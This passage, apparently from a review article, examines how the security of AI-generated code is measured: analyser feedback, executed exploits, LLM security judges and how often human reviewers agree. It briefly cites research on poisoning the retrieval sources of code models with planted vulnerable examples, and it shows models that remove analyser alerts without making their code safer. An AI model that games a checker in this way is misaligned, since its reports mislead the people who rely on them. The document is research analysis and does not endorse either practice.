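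### Using one analyser to guide and to measure

If a model revises its code until an analyser stops raising alerts, the same analyser will almost certainly report an improvement. Lunghi and colleagues tested whether the improvement was real for four methods: Steering, FDSP with Bandit, FDSP with Semgrep, and Comment, which inserts Semgrep's warning into the code as a comment before the model continues. The table shows the percentage-point change on RiskyPy in the share of programs that worked and had no alerts from either analyser, and in the share that worked and that the LLM judge rated secure.

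| Method | Qwen 14B, no alerts | Qwen 14B, judged secure | DeepSeek, no alerts | DeepSeek, judged secure | Qwen 72B, no alerts | Qwen 72B, judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 | 0.0 | +12.3 | −6.8 | +28.8 | +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 | −2.7 | +47.0 | +11.9 | +25.1 | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 | −4.1 | +43.8 | +13.7 | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 | −4.1 | +48.4 | +9.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 |

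All 12 gains in the "no alerts" columns are statistically significant, but only two of the gains measured by the judge are: DeepSeek with Steering and DeepSeek with FDSP using Bandit. With 73 tasks, a real gain of a few points could easily miss significance, but seven of the judge's 12 changes are losses. The judge also makes mistakes, and it agreed only moderately with two engineers.

The analysers may have contributed little even to the two significant gains. DeepSeek improved by 11.0 points with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own code without an analyser.

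Much of the difference between the two measures comes from false alarms. Before any guidance, 52.5% of DeepSeek's programs worked and were secure according to the judge, but only 10.0% worked and had no alerts. The "no alerts" share could therefore rise by more than 40 points without any program becoming safer. An alert can also disappear while the program stays insecure, either because the model rewrote the line in a form the rule doesn't recognise or because another flaw remains. With Steering, this happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of cases on RiskyPy, depending on the model.

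Other kinds of feedback can mislead in the same way. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini repair its solutions to the 119 CWEval tasks over five rounds with different kinds of feedback. They hid CWEval's own tests and used them only to measure the result.

| Source of feedback | Change in its own security rate | Change in programs that pass the hidden tests |
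|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| LLM judge that reads the code | +16.0 points | none |
| Attacks and expected outputs written by a model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |

In FALCON, the team's own method, a model writes attacks without predicting the correct outcome, and the system runs them. Fixed checks then judge the recorded behaviour, and the same model decides any cases the checks leave unclear. FALCON and CWEval both rely on executed attacks, which may partly explain why FALCON's gains carried over so well.

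CodeQL's gains also carried over, so an analyser's feedback can produce real improvement. The numbers are small, though, since 5.0 points is six programs and 6.7 points is eight. The model-written tests show that execution alone is not enough, because a model can pass a test that has the wrong expected output without making its code any safer.

### What happens when the tests get stronger

If an exploit makes a server reply with `root`, there is little doubt that the code is vulnerable, but if every exploit fails, an attacker might still succeed with one that nobody tried. Vero and colleagues therefore describe their security score as an upper bound.

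*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write new functional tests and exploits for the same 28 applications, to see how far the score could drop. GPT-5 suggests a possible weakness, writes an exploit for it and runs the exploit on a sample application. It then edits the application to repair the weakness, or to add it if it was absent. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one.

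Testing the same generated programs with the new exploits more than doubled the number marked insecure. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs that were both correct and secure fell from 60% to 44%, while the share that were correct stayed at 81%. The measured insecurity rate among its correct programs therefore rose from about 26% to 46%.

Some of the new exploits add variants of an old attack. In an image-sharing application, the original exploit uploads a malicious web page in place of an image. The new one also uploads two malicious SVG files, which are images that can contain scripts, and disguises one as a PNG. Other exploits target weaknesses the experts had not tested. In a file-search application, the experts checked whether a visitor could read files outside the permitted folder, and GPT-5 also found that a search term could run system commands.

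Part of the change comes from a broader definition of "insecure". For the logging application, the original benchmark lists two potential weaknesses, log injection and poor error handling. The new suite adds a test for improper input validation, which only 4.5% of 202 working programs passed. Failing this test does not by itself show that an attacker could do any harm.

Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the new exploits missed 164 that the original exploits had marked insecure, most often because the new ones didn't test for unencrypted passwords. Running both sets of exploits would therefore lower the scores further.

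Gaps between models also changed. When the prompt included a general reminder about security, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 70% to 52% on the original tests but by only 54% to 48% on the new ones. GPT-5 wrote the new tests, but von Arx and colleagues checked whether models do better on tests they helped create and found no systematic advantage.

The ranking of two models can depend on the sample applications used to develop the exploits. With Python samples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 43%. With Go samples, Claude scored 48% and Gemini scored 52%. Both sets of exploits ran against the same programs.

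Gaps in the tests also affect an analyser's measured accuracy, because a correct alert about an untested flaw counts as a false positive. The false positive rates for BaxBench in the earlier table may therefore be too high, though the server-address rule probably accounts for many of the alerts counted as false positives.

### Faulty and unfinished tests

A successful exploit does not always show that an application is insecure, although Vero and colleagues write that it guarantees this. Von Arx and colleagues found that exploits for resource exhaustion, where an attacker tries to use up a server's memory, were often spurious in both suites. Many of the new exploits sent a large number of requests at once, and a server legitimately needs more memory to handle more requests. The defence also often belongs in the web server's configuration, outside the code the model writes. Von Arx and colleagues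 left this weakness out of their main results.

For the rest, they audited all 71 new security tests and found one unsound. Four reviewers examined a sample of 12 applications and rated about 97% of the exploits as sound, but they agreed on only 23% of their ratings of whether an exploit was thorough enough to catch other vulnerable programs.

Attacks written by models need a further check because they can appear to succeed without exploiting the program. An attack might replace the function it is supposed to test, or open a forbidden file itself and report a leak. Le and colleagues screened for such false successes when they tested coding agents on whole projects, and rejected 11.4% of the generated attacks.

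Even exploits written by experts can contain mistakes. One of the calculator attacks in *BaxBench* requests the length of the account name, and the test checks for a reply of 4, the length of `root`. But the output of `whoami` ends with a line break, so the length is 5 and this check would miss a vulnerable server. Another attack in the list creates `danger.txt`, so the test can still detect the vulnerability in this case.

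Errors in functional tests matter too, because those tests determine which programs enter the security comparison. The test for a BaxBench application that turns images into an animation read each frame's duration in seconds, but the software library reported it in milliseconds. As a result, the test rejected nearly every correct program and accepted a few that had set the duration wrongly. Von Arx and colleagues corrected this test and one other. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* made three minor fixes to the tests in CWEval before using them.

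Some tests also never finish. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports the affected programs separately as "not assessed". In one run of 28 BaxBench applications, five were not assessed and exploits succeeded against nine of the other 23 (39%). Counting the five as secure would lower the insecurity rate to 32%, and counting them as insecure would raise it to 50%. In another run, with a coding agent that received security requirements, ten applications were not assessed and exploits succeeded against three of the other 18, so the rate could be anywhere from 11% to 46%.

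## Language models as security judges

Unlike an executed test, an LLM judge needs only the code and a prompt, so researchers can use one on thousands of programs, including fragments that would never run. How far to trust its verdicts depends on what the prompt asks. Five designs are common:

| Design | What the model receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | A program | Whether the program is vulnerable |
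| Named CWE | A program and one type of weakness | Whether the program has that weakness |
| Matching | A reported finding and the record of a known vulnerability | Whether both describe the same flaw |
| Alert sorting | An analyser's alert and the code around it | Whether the alert is real |
| Application review | A whole codebase | Which vulnerabilities it contains, and where |

### Open questions and named weaknesses

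*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested models with both an open question and a question naming a CWE. Its benchmark, CoV-Eval, starts from 54 programming scenarios in C and Python. For the open question, 20 models judged whether each of 531 programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, was vulnerable. The reference labels marked 477 of the programs as vulnerable.

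Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B shared the highest F1 score, 94.64%. Both had a recall of 100%, and a model that called every program vulnerable would get exactly the same F1 score. GPT-4o scored 94.62%. Its published scores imply that it flagged 475 of the 477 vulnerable programs, but also 52 of the 54 secure ones.

To score newly generated code, Mou and colleagues asked only whether each program contains the CWE that its task targets. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer this question and called the result VC-Judge. The table compares several detectors with human experts on solutions to the original tasks, solutions to more complex versions of those tasks, and repaired programs. A positive rate error means that the detector classified a larger share of programs as insecure than the experts did.

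| Detector | Agreement, original | Agreement, complex | Agreement, repaired | Rate error, original | Rate error, complex | Rate error, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | 78.2% | 74.2% | 77.9% | −1.4 | −6.3 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.4% | 72.5% | 71.7% | +13.4 | 0.0 | +8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.8% | 70.4% | +13.0 | +7.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 68.3% | 57.9% | −16.7 | −19.2 | −32.1 |
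| CodeQL | 63.4% | 71.3% | 55.8% | −34.0 | −37.3 | −36.3 |

GPT-4o does far better here than on the open question, though the programs also differ. GPT-4-turbo misjudged more than a quarter of the programs in the complex tasks, but its errors cancelled out, so its overall rate matched the experts' exactly.

VC-Judge's lead over GPT-4-turbo is small. The percentages fit samples of 216, 240 and 240 programs, which means leads of four, four and 15 programs. VC-Judge's training data also included 216 labelled solutions to the benchmark's tasks. If those are the same 216 programs, the first column partly tests VC-Judge on its training data.

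Specialised judges can lose accuracy on unfamiliar code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses a very small judge fine-tuned from Qwen3 0.6B. The judge was 95.5% accurate on familiar data but 83.8% accurate on 142 generated Python samples that people had labelled. CodeQL was 43.0% accurate on the same samples.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, report both kinds of error for a language model judge, which is more useful than accuracy alone. Two outside programmers reviewed 100 Python snippets that GPT-4o had written in an experiment where an attacker plants vulnerable examples for the model to copy, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge used a method from *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base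 Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), in which a model extracts patterns that introduce or fix vulnerabilities and then checks the code against them. In that earlier study, the method's accuracy was 77% to 81%, depending on the programming language.

Specificity in the table is the share of secure code that a detector labels secure, or 100% minus the false positive rate. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

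| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Youden's J | Reported insecurity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 71.2% | 77.1% | 0.48 | 48% |
| Bandit | 21.2% | 93.8% | 0.15 | 14% |
| Human reviewers | – | – | – | 52% |

The judge found 37 of the 52 vulnerable snippets and wrongly flagged 11 of the 48 secure ones, while Bandit found 11 and wrongly flagged three. If two models differed in how often they wrote vulnerable code, the judge would therefore show about half of the true difference, and Bandit about a seventh. But all the snippets came from requests about files, and copying from planted examples may have made their flaws more alike than usual.

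### Matching findings to known vulnerabilities

Matching is easier because the judge already has the answer. For example, a sign-in function might return the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password, but compute a password hash only if the user exists. An attacker can use the extra delay to learn which accounts are real. Spotting this in the code takes some insight, but a judge that has the vulnerability's record only needs to recognise whether a report describes the same delay.

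In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) ran five auditing methods, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 functions with vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 then judged each finding by comparing it with the CVE description, the developers' explanation of the fix and the fix itself. Two security researchers independently labelled a random sample of 50 findings. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with GPT-5.4 on 48.

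The 96% agreement makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. The five methods produced 912 findings, and only 122 matched a known vulnerability, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right about roughly 43 of the 50 sampled findings. The authors' check of every match the judge accepted is better evidence, and it found only one mistake. Both disagreements in the sample were genuine matches that the judge had rejected, so these errors made the auditing methods look slightly worse than they were.

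This kind of judge can't measure an insecurity rate by itself, because it doesn't determine whether unmatched findings are real. Liu and Böhme read the first finding that their method, CREED, produced for each function. Of these 50 findings, 23 matched the known vulnerability, 14 described other real vulnerabilities and 13 were false. Treating every unmatched finding as false would have put precision at 46% instead of 74%.

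### Sorting an analyser's alerts

Companies often want a model to discard an analyser's false alarms before a person sees them. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) tested this with 299 CVEs and 2,438 alerts from Semgrep's free edition. An agent received the suspicious lines and could usually search the rest of the project before giving its verdict.

Feiglin and Dar rank agents by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. Two of the 12 configurations scored below zero. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that drew on security expertise, scored 0.148. It accepted 58% of the CVEs but also, by calculation, about 35% of the Semgrep alerts. Only 17% of the cases it accepted were CVEs, compared with 11% of the whole set.

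The labels make these scores hard to interpret. Nobody reviewed the Semgrep alerts, which count as false unless they share a CWE or a function with a known vulnerability. The real vulnerabilities come from the CVE catalogue, whether or not Semgrep had flagged them. Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the entries to see whether the two sources could be told apart. They describe the classifiers' success as limited, but the best one scored 0.26 on the projects held back for testing, well above any agent's score. A future model could therefore do well partly by recognising where an entry came from.

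### Reviewing whole applications

An agent that reviews an application has to decide where to look as well as what counts as a vulnerability. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, present VulnBench 2.0, which measures this on 20 web applications with 108 reference vulnerabilities. All the authors work for Snyk, which sells one of the tested products, the analyser Snyk Code. A finding counted only if it had the right type and pointed to the right place, within two lines. For most data flows, that meant locating both the source and the sink. Each configuration ran once per application, in September 2026. These are five of the nine:

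| Configuration | Vulnerabilities matched (of 108) | Findings reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code 1.1305.1 | 89 | 425 | 20.9% |
| Claude Code security review, Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code security review, Sonnet 5 | 73 | 98 | 74.5% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 20.8% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 12.7% |

The difference between Snyk Code and Opus 5 could easily be due to chance, and together they matched 101 vulnerabilities. Snyk Code did better on flaws within a single file, while Opus 5 did slightly better on flaws that crossed files. Opus 5 also found mistakes about which user may change which data, and Snyk Code found none of these.

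The other columns depend heavily on how findings are scored. GPT-5.6 Sol located 80 of the 108 vulnerabilities in the right file, but it often reported the start of a function when the dangerous call was several lines below. This is inconvenient for a developer but doesn't affect a study that labels whole programs. Most of Snyk Code's unmatched findings were of types that the benchmark doesn't score, such as hard-coded passwords. Within the scored types, Snyk Code's precision was 69%, against 81% for Opus 5. Both figures are minimums, because the AI reviewers found at least seven real vulnerabilities that were missing from the reference set.

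Built-in instructions also affected the results. Claude Code's review command includes instructions to ignore regular expressions that an attacker can make very slow, and to report two other types of flaw only at extremely high confidence. Opus 5 matched 9 of the 20 vulnerabilities in these categories with the review command and 16 with a general audit prompt. Across the 19 applications where runs with both prompts finished, the general prompt matched 93 of 105 vulnerabilities and the review command matched 83, at almost the same precision.

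Snyk's role is a reason for caution about Snyk Code's score. AI models planted many of the vulnerabilities, and some of their prompts contained examples from a Snyk database, which could favour Snyk Code. These models included GPT-5.6 and Anthropic models, which could favour the AI reviewers. In the earlier comparison on Python CVEs, a slightly older Snyk release found only 11.9%, so the 82% here may depend heavily on the choice of vulnerabilities.

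In one configuration, Opus 5 received Snyk Code's findings before reporting its own. It matched 80 vulnerabilities, compared with 81 for the same model and effort setting without Snyk Code's findings, so it did not simply copy the analyser. Other judges may rely more on such evidence, and a judge that repeats an analyser's verdict is no longer an independent check on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives LLM auditors notes from static analysis, some of them false, and describes the auditors' deference to the notes as asymmetric.

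### Strictness, prompt wording and missing context

A judge's strictness often matters more than its knowledge of vulnerabilities. Amazon Web Services (AWS) measured this with its Deception Benchmark, described in its report *The state of AI for security*. About half of the 9,695 scored samples are vulnerable, and the secure ones look dangerous but contain a working defence. Twelve models each judged the samples with a direct prompt and with one that required a proof of exploit. The table shows eight of the models.

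| Model | False positive rate, direct | Recall, direct | False positive rate, proof of exploit | Recall, proof of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 98.9% | 10.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 98.5% | 10.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 98.7% | 63.6% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 99.1% | 58.6% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 99.9% | 42.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 99.1% | 32.0% | 83.2% |
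| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 99.8% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 94.8% | 24.9% | 83.2% |

If half the code were insecure, GPT-5.4 would report an insecurity rate of about 90% with the direct prompt and 38% with the other. The second prompt makes it much better at distinguishing insecure code from secure code (J rises from 0.18 to 0.56), but the reported rate is still about 12 points too low. The same model agreed with people on 48 of 50 findings when its task was matching.

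These false positive rates are far higher than researchers should expect on ordinary code, because AWS repeatedly tested its samples on frontier models and discarded or made harder the ones that the models easily got right. However, the direct-prompt results resemble those of the Qwen and Llama judges in the study by Dai and colleagues, which flagged nearly every generated program, so judges can also be too strict on code that wasn't chosen to be difficult.

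Instructions can also change what a judge finds. In Liu and Böhme's study, a Claude model found 54% of the known vulnerabilities when told to act as an expert in static analysis, and 78% with CREED's prompt, which directs it to identify what the developer assumed and when those assumptions fail. The number of findings also rose, from 141 to 310. A prompt written with security expertise helped in SASTBENCH too. One program was meant to block redirects to other sites but accepted addresses starting with `//`, which browsers treat as external. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed the flaw because the variable was called `pathname`. With the better prompt, it examined the check itself and found the flaw.

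Irrelevant wording in the prompt also affects judges' verdicts. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers to a coding task while changing only the prompt. A distracting cue cut the accuracy of a GPT-based judge from 77.5% to 62.5% on test-writing tasks. Some judges also failed to give a usable verdict, and one Qwen configuration answered in the required format only about 44% of the time. The study concerned code quality, but both problems also apply to security judges. Their missing verdicts need to be counted separately, like programs that an analyser can't parse.

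Better prompt wording can't supply facts that the judge doesn't have. In ten of the 13 false findings that Liu and Böhme read, a caller or another function prevented the reported danger. Some of AWS's samples pair identical code with different deployments, such as one with a network rule that blocks the attack. AWS reports that models did even worse on these, flagging the code without accounting for the rule provided with it. Short generated functions often come without callers or a deployment, so two equally skilled judges may assume different ones.

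### Variation between runs

Unlike an analyser with fixed rules, a language model may give different answers each time it scans the same code. Snyk (2026) measured this difference in June 2026 by having Snyk Code and five Claude configurations each scan ten small JavaScript projects five times, for 300 scans in total. Snyk Code's own 44 findings served as the reference, so its perfect score shows only that it reported the same findings each time.

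When a Claude configuration matched one of those findings, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 cases). Unmatched findings were much less stable. Of 161 distinct ones, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because a match required only the right type of vulnerability, whereas an unmatched finding had to recur on the same line to count as the same finding. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five unmatched findings, all of which appeared in more than one run, while Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

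Repetition doesn't make a finding correct. One project contained this function:

```javascript
function dbQuery(sql) {
  console.log("Query:", sql);
  return [];
}
```

Another part of the program builds an SQL command from a visitor's input and passes it to `dbQuery`, which only prints it. No database runs the command, yet Claude reported SQL injection in all 25 scans. In all 25 scans of a different project, Claude reported an SQL injection that was probably real and that Snyk Code had missed. A majority vote over repeated runs would remove many of the one-off findings but keep both of these.

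### A judge related to the code's author

A judge can be especially lenient towards models from its own company, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Liu and Böhme guarded against this by using an OpenAI model to judge Claude's findings, but they did not measure whether a Claude judge would have been more lenient.

CoV-Eval provides some indirect evidence on whether models are lenient towards their own code. GPT-4o caught over 99% of the vulnerable Codex programs but only 63% of the vulnerable programs in its own output. The published accuracy implies that its false positive rate also fell, from 96% on the Codex programs to roughly a third on its own, so it flagged both secure and vulnerable programs less often when it had written them. The reference labels for GPT-4o's code also appear to come from VC-Judge, which itself makes mistakes. A cleaner experiment would have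 several judges assess the same human-labelled programs from several models, and compare each judge's errors on code from related and unrelated models.

### Newer models and false alarms

Several of these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a judge built on a current model. CoV-Eval used GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and SASTBENCH used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) also tested older models, comparing GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 with three static analysers on ten small C# projects. The language models had higher recall than the analysers and F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, against 0.26 to 0.55, but their output was noisier.

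Results from 2026 also vary widely by task. Walker's *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (April 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 could detect up to a quarter of vulnerabilities confined to a single C function, with many false positives and results that varied between runs. Sinanan-Singh's *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (June 2026) tested 21 frontier models on 141 human-verified vulnerabilities, and the best model missed nearly four in ten. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) attributes many misses to models not looking in the right place, because models working alone overlook up to 90% of an application's endpoints. All three publishers sell related products or services.

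Models that got better at finding vulnerabilities have not reliably raised fewer false alarms. With AWS's direct prompt, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol missed almost no vulnerabilities, but their false positive rate rose from 81% to 92.5%. Anthropic's rate fell from 95.7% with Opus 4.8 to 41.5% with Opus 5, though Opus 5 missed a few more vulnerabilities. Opus 5 also had the highest J of the 12 models with each prompt. Some of its lead could come from how AWS built the benchmark, because a model that helped filter the samples would do worse on them than an equally good model released later.

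Snyk's results are mixed too. In VulnBench 2.0, Opus 5 matched 12 more vulnerabilities than Sonnet 5 with no loss of precision. In the June study, Opus 4.7 at maximum effort had slightly higher recall than Opus 4.6 at medium effort (71.4% vs. 68.0%), but its precision against Snyk's reference was much lower (69.6% vs. 91.5%).

A model that finds many real vulnerabilities may still flag a great deal of secure code, so reports of models finding serious flaws in well-tested software don't settle whether they are reliable security judges. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it called a major leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Are mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no* reviews the dispute over the model's abilities. The model found only one low-severity bug in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, but Firefox and Palo Alto Networks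 reported the opposite pattern.

AWS did not include OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra in the benchmark, though it notes that the model crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. AWS also tested only single answers to a prompt, so its figures don't cover agents that can run the program.

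## How far human reviewers agree

Much of the evidence about analysers and LLM judges depends on labels from human reviewers, who can overlook flaws and disagree about what counts as one.

### Two experts and fifty programs

Lunghi and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement when they checked the GPT-5.1 judge they used on RiskyPy. Two software engineering experts, with 8 and 7 years of experience, independently labelled the same 50 randomly selected programs. The experts used the judge's definition of "secure", which depends on whether code is exploitable in context.

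The experts agreed on 33 programs, or 66%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Expert 2: secure | Expert 2: insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Expert 1: insecure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The insecurity rate is therefore 40% according to the first expert and 66% according to the second. That 26-point gap is about twice the largest gap the judge found between models on RiskyPy (45.5% to 58.0% of working programs).

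By chance, the experts would both have said "secure" 20.4% of the time (0.60 × 0.34) and both "insecure" 26.4% of the time (0.40 × 0.66), a total of 46.8%. Kappa is then (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468), or 0.36. With only 50 programs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

In 15 of the 17 disagreements, the first expert said "secure" and the second said "insecure". If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.2% of the time. If the experts had ranked all 50 programs in the same order from safest to riskiest and only set the threshold for "insecure" at different points, they would still have disagreed on 13 programs, given how many each called insecure. Kappa would then have been 0.51.

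Lunghi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to strictness, but a more thorough reviewer would produce the same pattern. The second expert may have found 15 real flaws that the first overlooked, or objected to 15 programs that nobody could exploit, and we can't tell which from the counts.

### Why the judge agreed with both experts

The judge agreed with the first expert on 74% of the programs and with the second on 72%, which is more often than the experts agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence that the judge is right than it seems, because there are only two possible labels, so the judge has to match one expert whenever the two disagree. On the 17 disputed programs, it matched one expert nine times and the other eight times. If its labels on those 17 had been set by coin toss, and it had matched the experts on only 25 of the 33 programs where they agreed, it would still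 be expected to agree with each expert more often than they agreed with each other.

The 33 programs on which both experts agreed are a better test of the judge. It matched their label on 28 of them (84.9%, kappa 0.70). The published kappas imply that it missed 4 of the 18 programs both experts called insecure and flagged 1 of the 15 both called secure. That would be a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 7%, though these programs are probably easier to classify than average.

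Nobody knows the right answers for the disputed programs, so even if the experts were right every time they agreed, the judge's accuracy on all 50 programs could be anywhere from 56% to 90%. The same calculation shows that the judge labelled 42% of the programs insecure, which is almost the same as the first expert's rate but 24 points below the second's.

### One named weakness or any flaw in context

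Other studies report much higher agreement. Firouzi and Ghafari had reviewers check each program only for the CWE that its task targets. One reviewer labelled all 1,080 programs, and a second independently labelled 108 of them, one per task. Their kappa was 0.94. If the 108 programs contained the same share of insecure code as the full set, the two reviewers differed on about three.

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied 733 Python and JavaScript files containing code that developers had credited to an AI tool, usually GitHub Copilot. They ran CodeQL on every file, along with Bandit for Python or ESLint for JavaScript. Two authors then independently decided which alerts were real. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for files from projects that were entirely AI-written and 0.82 for files that were only partly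 AI-written, where they also had to decide whether the AI had produced the flagged code.

| Study | What the reviewers decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Whether a program contains one named CWE | 0.94 |
| Fu and colleagues | Whether an analyser's alert is a real weakness in AI-written code | 0.82–0.85 |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Whether a program has any flaw that is exploitable in context | 0.36 |

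One explanation is that reviewers agree more often on narrow questions than on broad ones. To check `show_user` for SQL injection, a reviewer only has to see whether the visitor's input becomes part of the command. To decide whether anyone could exploit a program in context, the reviewer has to consider every type of flaw and imagine who will run the code. For example, some RiskyPy tasks require requests to computed web addresses. Little can go wrong if the address comes from the person running the program on a laptop, but on a company's server the same code might let a stranger reach internal systems.

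*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) provides independent evidence that missing context matters. It examined functions from vulnerability datasets and found that none of the 151 vulnerable ones could be judged without information from outside the function. It also constructed contexts that would make 82 of the 90 "secure" functions it examined vulnerable. A reviewer who assumed the worst about every caller could therefore reject about nine in ten of the secure functions. RiskyPy programs are complete files, so less context is missing, but a file still doesn't show who will use it.

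However, naming a CWE doesn't always make the question narrow. In *VulInstruct* (2025), human evaluators and a GPT-5 judge disagreed on 9 of 50 cases. Some of these involved broad CWE categories, which made it easier for the judge to accept a partial match, and a few samples had the wrong CWE. In others, the developers had fixed the flaw at an earlier point in the program, so even experts struggled to identify the vulnerable branch.

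The studies also differ in ways other than the breadth of the question. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers were a doctoral student and a master's student who had received training and worked under the same faculty expert, so they may have learned to judge borderline cases the same way. Experience alone probably does not explain the difference, since the students agreed far more than the two experts in the RiskyPy study. The kappa of 0.94 may not describe the reviewers' original labels, because Firouzi and Ghafari report it as the agreement achieved "in the end", after describing how they resolved disagreements.

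The choice of programs may also affect agreement. RiskyPy focuses on tasks that trigger alerts, which probably selects for debatable code. In Fu's study, both reviewers looked at the same line with the same warning beside it, and neither had to find a flaw that the analysers had missed. Their kappa therefore measures agreement about alerts, and they might have agreed much less about whole files.

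Reviewers can apply the same written definition with very different strictness, even when the question doesn't involve security. In *RiskyPy*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) asked three reviewers with over six years of Python experience to use the same definition to judge whether 30 generated programs worked. One reviewer rejected three programs and another rejected 24, and the mean kappa between reviewers was 0.09.

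The breadth of the question could plausibly explain part of the gap, but none of these studies had the same reviewers answer both the narrow and the broad question about the same programs. That experiment would hold training, code and tool reports constant.

### How many flaws reviewers find

Two reviewers can also disagree because one missed something. In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers each reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as we would expect if reviewers differ partly in how readily they flag code.

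In later experiments, researchers planted flaws in Java code that participants reviewed online. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, recruited 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The code managed employees' holidays. For 80 participants it contained an SQL injection vulnerability, and for the other 66 it accepted a negative quantity that worked to the user's advantage. Participants first reviewed the code with no mention of security. The researchers then told them that it contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

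Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants a 160-line change to a registration system. The change had two flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function. One group received no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems.

| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a security prompt |
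|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative quantity (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 figures in the last column are totals for the same people after their second look, while the 2022 figures compare separate groups.

Prompting helped reviewers with every flaw, but many still missed them. The type of flaw also mattered a great deal. SQL injection and the negative quantity flaw both result from failing to check input, but SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable form. Reviewers and pattern-matching analysers may therefore both tend to miss flaws that lack a familiar pattern. If so, checking analysers against human labels would leave some of their misses undetected.

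In the 2022 experiment, two other groups received a checklist along with the security instructions. One list had 22 items, and the other had only the seven relevant to the code. Both lists had items pointing to the planted flaws, but neither significantly improved on the instructions alone. With the shorter list, 46% of reviewers found the logged password and 68% found MD5.

These rates probably understate what specialists can do. Most participants were ordinary developers reading unfamiliar code, and two security engineers who tried the 2022 task beforehand found both flaws. Still, at these rates, missed flaws alone could produce low agreement. If two reviewers each had an independent 46% chance of noticing the logged password, they would disagree on about half of the programs that contained it. Both would miss it in another 29%, which would enter the dataset labeled "secure" without dispute.

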